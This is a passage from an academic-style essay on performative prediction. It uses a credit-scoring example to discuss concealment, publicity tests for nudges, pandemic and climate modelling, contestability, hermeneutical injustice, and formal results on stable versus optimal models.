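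That seems about right for the credit union. The member could fairly say she would have liked to know, especially if she now borrows more because she thinks she is good at managing debt. If none of her decisions depend on the information, her complaint is weak. The borrower with the expensive loan has a much stronger one, because she needed the information to decide whether to sign. Concealment is most serious when the person hiding the information has reason to think the other person would use it in a decision that is hers to make.

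### Influence its author could defend openly

A different approach is to ask whether the influencer could defend the influence in public. Kant proposed a test of this kind for political action, and John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply the idea to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. They say a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens.

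The condition concerns what officials could say about a nudge if someone asked. It does not require the government to tell people about each one. The doctor who sits down passes easily, since she could explain herself to the patient and he would probably thank her. An advertiser who targets teenagers when they feel worthless would have more trouble explaining the practice to them.

A lender might well pass this test. It could say that it charges riskier applicants more, that the higher payments push some of them into default, and that it could not afford to lend to them otherwise. Borrowers may dislike this defence, but they can argue with it. The lender would find it harder to defend keeping quiet about the effect to make its scores look more accurate. But a test of the lender's willingness to speak will not reveal the problem if the lender has never noticed the effect, because it may sincerely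 believe that it could defend everything it does.

Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that publicity may not be enough. They imagine a government that uses subliminal advertising to reduce violent crime or excessive drinking, and announces this. They tend to think this is still objectionable, because people cannot see the messages and so cannot monitor them.

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), Luc Bovens distinguishes two ways a government can be open about influence. It can announce that it uses a type of influence, or it can make each instance open, so that people can tell when it is happening to them. The announced subliminal campaign is open only in the first sense. Bovens thinks a watchful person should be able to spot each instance, though officials need not point out every one, which would be tiresome. A student who looks carefully at a cafeteria counter can see that the salad is at the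 front and work out why, but a viewer can't detect an image that appears for a few milliseconds, however carefully they look. Bovens also suspected that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, though experiments are needed to test whether they still work once disclosed.

A lender could satisfy the general standard with two sentences on its website, saying that it sets rates using scores and that higher rates cause some borrowers to default. A borrower who read them would still not know whether the score had raised her own rate, or by how much.

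The lender would have to put more in the loan offer for the borrower to detect how the score affected her. Suppose the offer says that her payments are $300 a month, that they would have been $260 with a better score, and that borrowers like her default 12 per cent of the time at the higher payment and 9 per cent at the lower one. She can now see exactly how the score changed her payments, but she can see its effect on her risk only as an average. If she defaults, neither she nor the lender can tell whether she is one of the three in every hundred who would have repaid at the lower payment.

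When a prediction changes an outcome through somebody else's action, Bovens's standard can be met for the action but often not for its result. The lender still has to show her the action, but nobody can fairly demand the kind of detection that is possible in a cafeteria, where the student can see both the salad and herself reaching for it.

### Models built to change behaviour

Philosophers of science have had a version of this argument about models of the COVID-19 pandemic. It began when *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) discussed a report that researchers at Imperial College London released on 16 March 2020. A graph in the report showed projected demand for critical care beds rising far above the number available. The British government drastically changed its strategy that day. Its scientific advisers had earlier recommended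 choosing from a range of measures, but on 18 March they told it that schools had to close immediately.

Because the government acted, the worst projections did not come true. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. Nobody thinks less of the doctor if the patient changes his habits and survives. They suggest that people may likewise count a model's good effects in its favour afterwards. But they reject "wishful modelling", in which modellers build, select or use a model in order to have such effects.

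Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". According to Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025), they argue that public health measures have drawbacks as well as benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits are worth it. Scientists should therefore supply the estimates that let people decide. A scientist who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home has made the decision for them, while claiming only to follow the science.

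On this view, the public needs an honest estimate, and disclosing the scientist's purpose would not provide one. If she admits that she exaggerated the death toll to encourage caution, people know not to trust her figure, but they still don't know the right one. In a later book, *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard call for strategies to manage the value judgements that go into models, and consider letting the public take part. Taking part would give people knowledge and some control before the model reaches them.

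Winsberg himself thinks that people should evaluate a model by its adequacy for its purpose, rather than its truth or accuracy. In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) begins from the same view but goes further than he and his colleagues did in 2021, arguing that changing the target can be a legitimate purpose from the start. His main example is mechanism design, the branch of economics in which researchers work out rules under which people's separate choices lead to a good overall result. Economists have used it to design auctions of radio spectrum, assign pupils to schools and match organ donors with recipients. When they design an auction, they want the real auction to behave like the model, and are not trying to predict an auction that would have happened anyway.

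He also denies that such a purpose has to distort how people weigh costs and benefits. Suppose a modeller wants more people to get vaccinated, so she publishes a model showing how a person's risk of catching a disease depends on how many others have had the vaccine. If the model is accurate, it helps each reader judge whether the vaccine is worth the discomfort, and her wish to increase uptake does no harm. If she exaggerates the risk to increase uptake further, she imposes her values on the public. Van Basshuysen thinks Winsberg and Harvard would be right to condemn the exaggeration but wrong to blame it on her purpose.

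This is a good answer to the word "never", but it leaves a gap, because a modeller can steer people without saying anything false. In the 2021 paper's example, pandemic modellers chose critical care demand and deaths as their main outcomes, which may have made these more prominent than economic or psychological effects. Even if each number were correct, this choice could push readers one way. Van Basshuysen's condition is that nobody uses the model "insincerely or deceptively", but his example of such use is exaggeration. He leaves it unclear whether a truthful modeller who hides her reasons for choosing those outcomes would be insincere.

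Ortmann thinks this kind of hiding matters in itself. He calls the practice performative paternalism because a scientist who uses a model to steer people acts for their supposed good without their consent. He lists four wrongs she may commit: hiding what she is doing, taking on a role that belongs to politicians or central bankers, misrepresenting the thing she is modelling, and overruling people who would have preferred another outcome. He thinks these objections no longer apply when everyone can see what the influencer is doing and she has a mandate to do it. The doctor has a mandate because her patient came to her for advice, and the auction designers had one because a government hired them.

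Public knowledge addresses some of these wrongs better than others. A scientist who announces her purpose is no longer hiding it, but she may still have no right to steer the public, and telling the people she overrules will not make them feel better. Ortmann's acceptable cases combine openness with some kind of permission. In lending, a borrower's signature can hardly count as permission for an effect that nobody mentioned to her.

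He goes on to defend some influence that is not open, using climate policy as his example. Political scientists and economists often describe it as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country does better by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave this description "high confidence". Kopec argued in 2017 that governments might conclude that cooperation is hopeless and keep emitting, which would make the description true. Ortmann and Walter Veit proposed that researchers instead use more hopeful models, such as ones in which cooperation develops over repeated dealings. They think the evidence does not settle which model is right.

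Ortmann argues that once a model is having harmful effects, a scientist can only keep using it, say nothing, or replace it with another. Each option will affect what happens, and she cannot get everyone's consent to any of them. Since she must choose one, he concludes that at least one of these paternalistic options must be justified.

Ortmann considers disclosure as a fourth option but mostly sets it aside because, he says, it is not always available and a long account of a report's own effects would be out of place in the IPCC's summary for policymakers. This is the weakest part of his argument. The summary has room for one sentence saying that the description may discourage cooperation, and the full report has room for the rest. Ortmann also says that disclosure amounts to replacing the model with one that includes its own effects. If so, the scientist can replace it openly or quietly,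 and his own list of wrongs gives her a reason to do it openly. He has shown that she can't avoid influencing people, but not that she has to hide it. The example also depends on whether the tragedy of the commons has discouraged governments, a claim Ortmann finds convincing but that would be very hard to establish.

### Influence that everyone can see

In his later work on performative power, van Basshuysen finds fault with influence that exceeds a result's epistemic merit, meaning roughly how well the result supports accurate beliefs. Disclosure may not correct this. He calls it a monopoly when a single result has too much influence, and a tyranny of the majority when many similar results are individually weak but powerful together.

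Van Basshuysen's example is a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economies consistently shrink when public debt exceeds 90 per cent of GDP. The paper got a lot of attention, and politicians used it to justify cutting public spending after the financial crisis. Other economists published findings that seemed to agree with it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and his co-authors reported a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the method. Van Basshuysen says the case is a monopoly only if the paper was among the causes of the cuts.

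This paper's influence was public. It appeared under its authors' names in a leading journal, and the people who relied on it said so, but readers didn't know about its faults. An influence can therefore be public and still illegitimate, and publicizing this one more would only have increased its power. As a remedy, van Basshuysen suggests more competition between views, for example by hiring economists with different methods and bringing a wider range of researchers into policy advice.

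The same diagnosis applies to lending. If every bank in a country buys its credit scores from one company, a mistake in that company's model can raise a borrower's rate wherever she applies. Several companies that train their models on the same records could have much the same effect. Even if the borrower knew all this, she might still be unable to find a lender that judges her differently.

Comparing power with merit is difficult, however, because power can create the appearance of merit, as it did for the police captain who sent extra patrols to random hotspots. A regulator who checked only whether accurate models had the most influence might approve the very models that should worry her. Van Basshuysen notes that a prediction may be right only because it shaped its target, and that we may need a stricter standard than whether it matched the outcome. He does not claim to know when power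 becomes excessive.

His diagnosis also misses the problem of secrecy, which Susser and colleagues catch. He is writing about science, where results are normally public. Suppose a company has an excellent model of what makes people buy things and uses it on them in secret. The model's power matches its merit, so it is no monopoly in his sense, but its targets still have a complaint. A system can be secretive without having undeserved power, and it can have undeserved power without being secretive. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), from which he borrows the term, leaves out merit and measures only how far a firm can steer a population through its algorithms. This company would score high on that measure, but a high score would not by itself show that the steering is wrong.

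### What intention adds

Suppose three scoring companies each have a model that leads lenders to charge rates that push 3% of high-risk borrowers into default. None of the borrowers knows about this, and from their point of view the companies are identical.

One company found the effect in its own records and did not tell lenders or borrowers about it. It has deceived them, or at least withheld something they needed. Had they known, some borrowers would have refused their loans and some lenders would have reconsidered their rates. The company can't claim, as the scoring company did in the last section, that it only estimated the risk, because it knows this is false. Even a borrower who repaid has a complaint, since the company partly took a decision about her loan away from her.

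Another company has ten years of rates and repayments on file but has never compared them, so it has no finding to hide. Susser and colleagues would not call it a manipulator, since they require intention. Although Klenk's account is about carelessness, he probably wouldn't either, because the company was not trying to get borrowers to do anything. Its fault is negligence, which depends on how likely the harm was and how easily the company could have found it. A borrower who repaid has less to complain of than in the case of concealment, though the company still exposed her to a risk without checking.

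Some cases fall between the two. A manager may suspect the effect but decide not to look, so that she never has to either tell somebody or lie. Ortmann thinks that scientists who expect their work to change its target cannot escape responsibility by pretending not to expect it. He calls this pretence "ex-ante ignorance" and regards it as a way of misrepresenting the target, possibly a worse one than steering it knowingly.

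The last company tried to find out and couldn't. Perhaps lenders refused to share their rates, or every high-risk borrower paid the same rate, so there was nothing to compare. The company has not concealed anything or been careless. Builders may be tempted to claim this excuse too often. Ian Hacking suggested that people's reactions to being classified are too unpredictable for scientists to manage, but van Basshuysen agrees with Marion Godman and Caterina Marchionni that such claims are exaggerated. He also thinks that scientists have only limited control over how much power their results acquire, so institutions should share responsibility. In this case, lenders who refused to share their rates would deserve some of the blame.

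Even this company knows that nobody has ruled out the effect, and it can easily tell the borrowers, who don't know this. If it lets them believe that the score merely measures their finances, it is hiding its own uncertainty, and it no longer has the excuse that it could not have known. A company that later learns of the effect, say in March, and still hasn't told borrowers by December is concealing it, even if it was innocent before March.

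## What people need to know in order to resist or challenge

A scoring company that suspects its scores are pushing some borrowers into default can tell them so, but the warning helps only if they can do something with it. People who object to hidden influence often assume that its victims are helpless because they don't know about it. Written out as an argument, the assumption looks like this:

1. To resist an influence, a person must know that something is influencing her, and in which direction.
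2. To challenge it, she must know that a system contributed to what happened to her and who runs that system. She also needs evidence of an error and a body that will listen.
3. A person who is unaware of the influence does not know these things.
4. She can therefore neither resist the influence nor challenge it.

An unaware person lacks this knowledge almost by definition. The claims about what people need in order to resist or challenge an influence are more doubtful. Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not show that telling people about an influence gives them power over it, since they might also lack something else they need.

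### Resisting an influence one has not noticed

The borrower from the last section pays $300 a month instead of $260 and has a 12 per cent chance of default instead of 9. The score affects her through her monthly bill, and she can see that $300 is a lot of money even if she has never heard of credit scoring. If she cancels a holiday and saves enough to cover a few bad months, her risk may fall back to 9 per cent or lower.

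The borrower never set out to defeat the score, so she has not resisted in the fullest sense. But she responded deliberately to what endangered her, and she could do the same with her next loan. Another borrower may thwart the prediction by accident, for example by finding a better-paid job that spring. Without the job, she would have had no protection. Such accidents show that unaware people don't always end up as predicted, but they don't show a capacity to resist, because a person can use that capacity when she needs it.

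Habits can also protect people from influences they have never heard of. Someone who always asks several lenders for a quote, or reads more than one newspaper, is harder to steer, even if she doesn't suspect anyone is trying.

Resisting is harder when a system shapes what a person believes or wants. If a news feed gradually gives a reader a taste for angrier politics, he gets no outside sign of it. He would have to notice the change in himself, which is hard because the new taste feels like his own.

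In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After seeing several pictures, she realises that she wants a warm neighbourhood café instead. The system may have uncovered a preference she already had, or it may have helped to create one. If it helped to create one, different pictures could have led her to want something else, and she can't work out how far the system moved her because she had no settled view of cafés to start from. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it leaves the question of how often this happens to future experiments.

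People need to know the direction of an influence to correct for it, but the reader can escape it by deleting the app, even if he doesn't know which way it was pushing him. Fourati and colleagues also recommend that AI systems let users compare alternatives, return to earlier versions and try a different path. The person who wanted a café could go back to her first picture and see what she ended up with after a different set of suggestions. She could do this without knowing how strongly the system had influenced her, so these options are more useful than a general warning that it might have.

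### Knowing and still being unable to resist

A borrower may fully understand the effect of her credit score and still have to take the expensive loan, because she needs a car to get to work and only one lender will lend to her. Knowing how credit scoring works doesn't lower her payment, and if rent and food use up the rest of her income, she can't save either.

Knowing about an influence doesn't always help a person resist it, even when they are free to act on what they know. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl, 2025) discusses teenage girls who know that the pictures they see on social media are posed and filtered. Many have discussed this at school, yet the pictures still make them feel worse about themselves. Milano and Prunkl think the girls have the right concepts but fail to apply them to their own lives. A simpler explanation is that knowing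 where a feeling comes from doesn't always get rid of it, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look bent after one has measured them. It is hard to tell how much of the girls' anxiety comes from the pictures, since anxious girls may also spend more time looking at them. But if the pictures do cause some of it, another lesson about filters is unlikely to help much.

Knowing about a prediction can even help make it come true. A borrower who learns that she will probably default may start saving, but she may instead decide that she has no hope of repaying the loan and use what money she has to pay her other debts.

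Models of collective action and observations of workers suggest that people who can't resist alone can sometimes resist together, but they first have to find each other.

Awareness is therefore not sufficient for resisting, and whether it is necessary depends on how the influence works. The borrower can respond to the bill without knowing about the effect, though knowing gives her a reason to save before she gets into trouble, or to refuse the loan. The reader has nothing like a bill to respond to, so he can hardly resist deliberately without knowing that his feed may be changing his tastes. A habit he adopted for some other reason might still protect him.

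### Domination and the power to contest

If a borrower can't avoid an influence, she may still be able to make somebody answer for it. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why this matters in *Republicanism* (1997). He thinks a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her choices without having to take her interests into account. He calls this domination. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

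Governments interfere with people all the time, for instance by taxing them. Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone if citizens can effectively contest their decisions. He doesn't think consent is enough, since people can agree to an arrangement that puts them at somebody's mercy. Contesting a decision requires a basis for the complaint, a channel for making it, and a forum that will give it a proper hearing.

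Pettit developed this account of contestation mainly for governments, but it also applies fairly well to a lender that its customers can't avoid. A borrower who has other lenders can walk away, but a borrower with no alternative depends on the lender's goodwill unless she can contest what it does. The power to challenge therefore matters most to people who are least able to resist.

The lender's power over the borrower doesn't depend on her ignorance. Pettit's requirements are a basis for complaint, a channel and a forum. Knowledge gives the borrower the basis and may help her find the channel, but it can't create the forum.

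Some recent writers on AI distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation partly by whether people can contest it. Fourati and colleagues accept that any AI system that makes suggestions will influence what its users want. They call this manipulation when it undermines a user's ability to "recognize, inspect, contest, or redirect" the influence. Susser and colleagues' definition, discussed in the last section, requires manipulation to be hidden. Under Fourati and colleagues' definition, a system could tell its users exactly how it was steering them and still be manipulative if it gave them no way to redirect its influence.

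The word "or" can be read in two ways, though, and both cause problems. If losing any one of these abilities is enough for manipulation, an honest lender with no competitors manipulates a borrower who understands everything but can do nothing about it. It would be more natural to say that the lender dominates her. If manipulation requires losing all of them, a system that lets users see its influence but never change it is not manipulative, which seems too lenient. Asking about each ability separately is better, because a lender or a software company can restore one without the others.

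In *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, Simion (2025) writes about systems that keep adjusting their influence to a person's behaviour and emotions. He wants the ability to contest this influence to be structural. This seems right for influence that changes from day to day, since a person who worked out on Monday how an app was steering her might be out of date by Friday.

### What the borrower can do with each piece of knowledge

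| What the borrower learns | How it helps her resist | How it helps her challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lender used a score from a particular company | She can look for a lender that uses a different one | She knows whom to write to |
| The score put her in the high-risk group and added $40 a month | She can borrow less or refuse the loan | She can dispute false entries in her records |
| Higher payments make default more likely | She can save before she gets into trouble | She can object to the score's effect as well as its accuracy |
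| The extra payments raise the risk from 9 to 12 per cent | She can judge whether the loan is worth it | She can show how serious the effect is for borrowers like her |
| Other borrowers have had the same experience | She can act together with them | She has cases to compare with her own |

The borrower can start challenging the lender before she knows that the score affects her chance of default. If her file wrongly says that she missed a payment, she can have it corrected and may get a lower rate. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2023) reports that privacy advocates and regulators increasingly want organisations to disclose scores and how they use them, partly so that people can appeal. Such disclosure lets her argue that the score is wrong about her, but she needs to know that it affects her chance of default before she can argue that it is harming her.

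The argument at the start of this section is also wrong to require the borrower to have evidence of an error. The score put her in the high-risk group and she defaulted, so there is no error to indicate a problem. Her complaint could indicate it instead, but only if she can complain about a prediction that came true.

She needs evidence of what would have happened at $260 a month, which her one loan can't provide. Even with perfect statistics, she might lose her case. At the higher payment, 12 borrowers in every hundred default. Assuming that higher payments never prevent a default, 9 of those 12 would have defaulted at the lower payment too, so the chance that the extra $40 made the difference for any one of them is 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. A tribunal that asked whether the score had more likely than not caused her default would have to reject her claim, and the other eleven for the same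 reason. But in 10,000 such loans, the higher payments would have caused about 300 defaults, so a challenge to the lender's practice could succeed even if every individual complaint failed.

People who challenge a score often have to meet a higher standard of proof than the score did. Milano and Prunkl quote the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who complains in *Weapons of Math Destruction* that a mere probability can seriously disrupt someone's life, while the person who objects needs an ironclad case. A right to an explanation may help, but only if somebody has the authority to act on the explanation.

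### Missing concepts

A person may have all the relevant facts about her own life and still not understand what has happened to her. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this "hermeneutical injustice", which she defines as "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of marginalisation (quoted in COHUBICOL's *automated hermeneutical injustice*).

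Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, whom a man sexually harassed before anybody had a name for it. Wood could neither make sense of the experience nor explain it to others. She came to understand it after she spoke to Lin Farley, whose seminar students at Cornell University had talked about unwanted sexual advances. The women compared their experiences, found that they had a common problem, and coined the term "sexual harassment".

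Milano and Prunkl apply this idea to algorithmic profiling, in which a system infers things about a person from her data. They describe three ways understanding can fail. First, nobody may have formed the necessary concept. Second, some people may have it but be unable to get decision-makers to accept it. For example, social media users may see a new kind of harmful post but have no say in the categories that moderators apply. Third, the concept may be widely available, but the person affected may not realise it applies to her. A woman who knows that hiring software can discriminate may still believe an employer who tells her she lacked a qualification, because the explanation sounds plausible and only a comparison with other applicants would show that it was misleading.

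The borrower's difficulty is mostly of this last kind. She can say that the payments ruined her without knowing the word "performativity", but if the lender tells her that she already had too much debt, she may accept this and never ask whether the rate mattered. A missing concept is a bigger obstacle when a system sorts people into groups that have no ordinary name, because someone can hardly complain about the treatment of a group she doesn't know she belongs to. Milano and Prunkl mention Facebook's machine-generated categories of similar users, which often don't match any recognisable social group.

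It is less clear whether this counts as an injustice in Fricker's sense. Clanchy (2023) argues in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* that Fricker requires the person's difficulty to result from the marginalisation of a group she belongs to, which excludes an example Fricker herself takes from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Milano and Prunkl argue that profiling does most damage to groups that are already disadvantaged. But belonging to such a group makes no difference to the power to challenge, since a prosperous borrower who misunderstands her default is no better able to complain about it than a poor one.

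### People who cannot compare cases

Wood's case depended on women being able to meet and compare their experiences. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021), Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that personalised systems make this much harder. Readers of a printed newspaper all see the same advertisements and know that the other readers see them too. But two visitors to its website may see different ones, and neither knows what the other has been shown. Milano and colleagues call this epistemic fragmentation.

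A person may see a wide variety of advertisements and still not know what anyone else sees. This differs from a filter bubble, in which a person sees too narrow a range of views. A woman who gets only advertisements for low-paid jobs can't tell whether they are the only jobs around or whether a system is showing the better ones to men. Likewise, a borrower who receives her loan offer privately doesn't know that a neighbour with similar finances pays $260.

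Fragmentation also hides harm from people who could complain on others' behalf. Milano and colleagues say that complaints about exploitative advertising used to come mainly from people who were not at risk. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report a fashion advertisement that played on teenagers' worries about their bodies. They knew enough to see the problem and cared about the people it might hurt. But if a platform shows the fashion advertisement only to teenagers, the teacher never sees it.

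### Challenges by other people

Third parties have still exposed problems that the people affected knew nothing about. Milano and Prunkl discuss an American health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. It used the cost of past care as a measure of health, and Black patients had received less care. The patients didn't know that an algorithm was assessing them, and even if they had, they might not have been able to see or understand their scores. Scientists found the disparity while running routine checks on data from a large hospital. The fault was bias rather than performativity, but the case shows that people other than those who would benefit can start a challenge.

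Outsiders can also collect and compare cases that individuals can't compare themselves. Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2021) describe broadcasters who asked their audiences to send in the targeted advertisements they saw. Campaign groups and academics analysed such advertising and showed where it could be harmful or untrue. Britain's advertising regulator has used online avatars posing as children to find out which advertisements a child would see.

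However, regulators have trouble finding harms they are not already looking for. A regulator that uses avatars has to decide in advance which groups to imitate, and may overlook a group that nobody has yet recognised as vulnerable. Noticing what people are not shown is particularly difficult. Milano and colleagues therefore propose a "civic model", in which ordinary people can see part of what others see and help monitor the system. For example, platforms could target only broad groups and deliberately include some people from outside them, so a teacher might see some of the advertisements meant for her students. Milano and colleagues also consider limiting the share of advertisements that platforms may target, or banning targeting altogether, but they admit that none of their proposals would be enough alone.

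Somebody has to be aware of an influence before anyone can challenge it, but this need not be the person it affects. She must be aware of it if she wants to bring the complaint herself, and her awareness often helps others, since she may be the only person who knows that she was managing well until the rate went up. Even then, she may lack evidence or have nobody to complain to.

On Pettit's account, relying on third parties also has a drawback. A journalist or regulator may decide that a borrower's problem is too small to pursue. If she can't complain herself, her protection depends on their goodwill, which is better than depending on the lender's but still leaves her with little control. A good system would let others act for people who don't know what is happening to them, and let those people demand an answer themselves once they find out.

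### The burden on the person who knows

When people learn about an influence, others may expect them to deal with it. Milano and colleagues criticise the "awareness strategy" in advertising, which gives consumers explanations of why they see an advertisement and some control over the data behind it. They argue that the explanations are inadequate and that even a careful consumer can't detect practices such as charging different people different prices. Platforms defend targeting by saying that it saves people from searching through irrelevant material. If people have to investigate each advertisement to protect themselves, they lose much of that benefit.

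Disclosure can make a challenge harder. Suppose the lender warns the borrower that the higher payments make her more likely to default. She signs because she has no better offer, and later she defaults. The lender can now say that it warned her and that she accepted the risk. The warning gave her no more choice, and it took away one of her best arguments, that the lender hadn't told her about the risk.

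This is a good reason not to let the warning replace the lender's other duties, but a poor reason to keep borrowers ignorant, because some of them could have used the warning to save money or refuse the loan. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen hold developers and users of criminal risk scores morally accountable for the harm the scores cause, and a similar principle makes sense in lending. However well a borrower understands her loan, only the lender can stop charging a rate that does more harm than the money is worth.

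## What formal models show about ignorance and knowledge

Whether knowledge would help a lender or a borrower depends partly on how each would act on it. Researchers in machine learning and economics have built mathematical models in which they assume how each would act and work out what follows. These models can refute a general claim, such as that a builder who understands the feedback will do less harm, by providing a single counterexample. They are not evidence that real lenders or borrowers behave as assumed.

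### Retraining on data the model has changed

Builders normally choose the model that best fits their past records and assume that new cases will come from the same source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its framework, the data depend on which model is used, because people act on the model.

This gives two meanings to the claim that a model is the best one available. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better. It is performatively optimal if it makes smaller errors on its own data than any other model would make on the data that other model would produce. In symbols, if D(m) is the data that result from using model m:

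- m is stable if no alternative n has a smaller error on D(m) than m has.
- m is optimal if no alternative n has a smaller error on D(n) than m has on D(m).

The credit example shows how far apart these can be. Take a group of borrowers with identical records, so that the model announces a single risk of default, q, for all of them. The lender sets their interest rate accordingly, and the share who then default is

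p = a + e × q

Here a is the default rate if the lender treats the borrowers as perfectly safe, and e is the feedback strength. For example, let a be 0.20 and e be 0.5.

A builder who doesn't know about the feedback starts by announcing a predicted default rate of 20 per cent. The lender charges more than it would charge safe borrowers, and 30 per cent default. The builder concludes that the prediction was too low and retrains the model on the new records.

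| Announced risk | Default rate that follows |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 35% | 37.5% |
| 37.5% | 38.75% |
| 40% | 40% |

Each round halves the remaining distance to a/(1 − e), which is 40 per cent. At that point the prediction matches the outcome, so she has no reason to retrain. But the model causes half of the defaults, since only 20 per cent of these borrowers would default if the lender treated them as safe.

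Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining will settle on a stable model if the penalty for errors is smooth and curves upwards like a bowl, and if the data don't change too much when the model changes. In the credit example, the last condition means that e must be below 1. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They present the result as reassuring for builders, who often regard retraining as endless because the data keep changing. It is less reassuring for the borrowers, because retraining settles only when the model is causing half of their defaults.

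In their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe. A builder with only the final records can't tell whether the model causes half of the defaults or none, because she would see the same 40 per cent if a were 0.40 and e were zero.

She could have learned more from the earlier rounds. When the announcement rose by ten points, from 20 to 30 per cent, the default rate rose by five points, so the feedback strength must be 0.5 if nothing else changed. She can work this out only if she kept the old announcements. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on when builders can recover the effect from such records by treating past predictions as one more input. The method has a guarantee if the predictions were partly random or could take only a few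 separate values, but not if they varied smoothly and were determined entirely by the borrowers' features.

### What a builder can do with the knowledge

Now let the builder know both a and e, and let her want the smallest possible squared error, a common measure of accuracy. Its expected value is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the mismatch between the announcement and the default rate. The second part arises because even a correct rate doesn't reveal which individuals will default. It is largest when half of them default and zero when all or none do. Substituting a + 0.5q for p reduces the whole expression to a + (0.5 − 2a)q, which is a straight line in q, so the best announcement is always at one end of the scale.

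| a | Announcement | Default rate | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0% (optimal) | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 80% (stable) | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 100% (optimal) | 90% | 0.10 |

When a is 0.20, her knowledge helps the borrowers. She announces that they are perfectly safe, and half of the defaults disappear. But she knows the announcement is false, and a lender that relied on it to cover its losses would lose money.

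When a is 0.40, her knowledge hurts the borrowers. She announces that everyone will default, and ten more borrowers in every hundred do. She doesn't want to harm them, but borrowers are easier to predict when nearly all of them default than when a fifth repay.

A builder who didn't know about the feedback would reject both changes because each would look less accurate on her existing records. If she tested an announcement of 0 per cent on the records from the stable point, where 40 per cent defaulted, its error would be 0.40 instead of 0.24. If she tested 100 per cent on records where 80 per cent defaulted, its error would be 0.20 instead of 0.16. Her ignorance would keep the default rate needlessly high in the first group but protect borrowers in the second.

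Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as learning versus steering. A builder can reduce her errors by fitting the present data better, or by moving people to where they are easier to predict. Only a builder who knows about the feedback, or discovers it by experiment, can steer deliberately.

The harm in the second case comes from combining this knowledge with the aim of accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish that aim from trying to bring about a particular outcome. A builder who wanted as few defaults as possible would announce 0 per cent to both groups. Real lenders mostly want profit, so they might choose either announcement, depending on how much they earn from high rates before a borrower defaults.

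With weak feedback, the choice matters much less. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the penalty for errors curves steeply enough and the data respond only moderately to the model. For instance, if e is 0.1 and a is 0.20, the stable announcement is about 22 per cent and the optimal one about 19. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general, and develop methods for finding the optimal model directly. Anyone who uses these methods to maximise accuracy should check which way the resulting model moves people.

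### When borrowers find out

The two reactions described in the last section, saving and giving up, change e in opposite directions. If borrowers who learn of the effect start saving, e might fall to 0.25, and with a at 0.20 the stable default rate would be about 27 per cent instead of 40. If they give up, e might rise to 0.6, and the stable rate would be 50 per cent.

The mathematics works with either number, so choosing between them requires evidence about how people react to disclosure, such as the experiments in the next section.

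Discouraged borrowers are also more exposed to a builder who knows about the feedback. When e is 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.20 whether she announces 0 per cent or 100 per cent. The default rate is 20 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, but a builder who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

The basic framework cannot represent the moment when borrowers find out. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is deployed. That assumption fails if borrowers read about credit scoring between deployments, so in the example above the modeler has to change e by hand. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention two later extensions that relax the assumption. In one, the data depend on earlier deployments, and in the other, people trust a model less after it has made inaccurate predictions.

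Loss of trust would limit some kinds of steering. If a fifth of the borrowers the builder calls perfectly safe default, people will stop believing her. But their disbelief won't weaken an effect that works through the interest rate, as long as the lender still believes her.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also concede that their framework doesn't capture Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them, which in time changes the categories. This omission is serious for anyone interested in awareness. A borrower who comes to see herself as a bad risk may change her plans for years, and lenders may then revise what they mean by a bad risk, but a fixed formula for next year's default rate includes neither change.

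### Public predictions that stay correct

In the credit example, the builder reached a correct prediction by retraining. Another approach is to allow for people's reactions in advance, as with the wheat price earlier. The argument that this can work dates to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made it for prices and Herbert Simon made it for elections.

Their argument assumes only that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it by plotting the outcome against the announcement in a square, with both running from 0 to 100 per cent. The curve runs from some point on the left edge to some point on the right. Because it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where the outcome equals the announcement. In the credit example this happens at 40 per cent.

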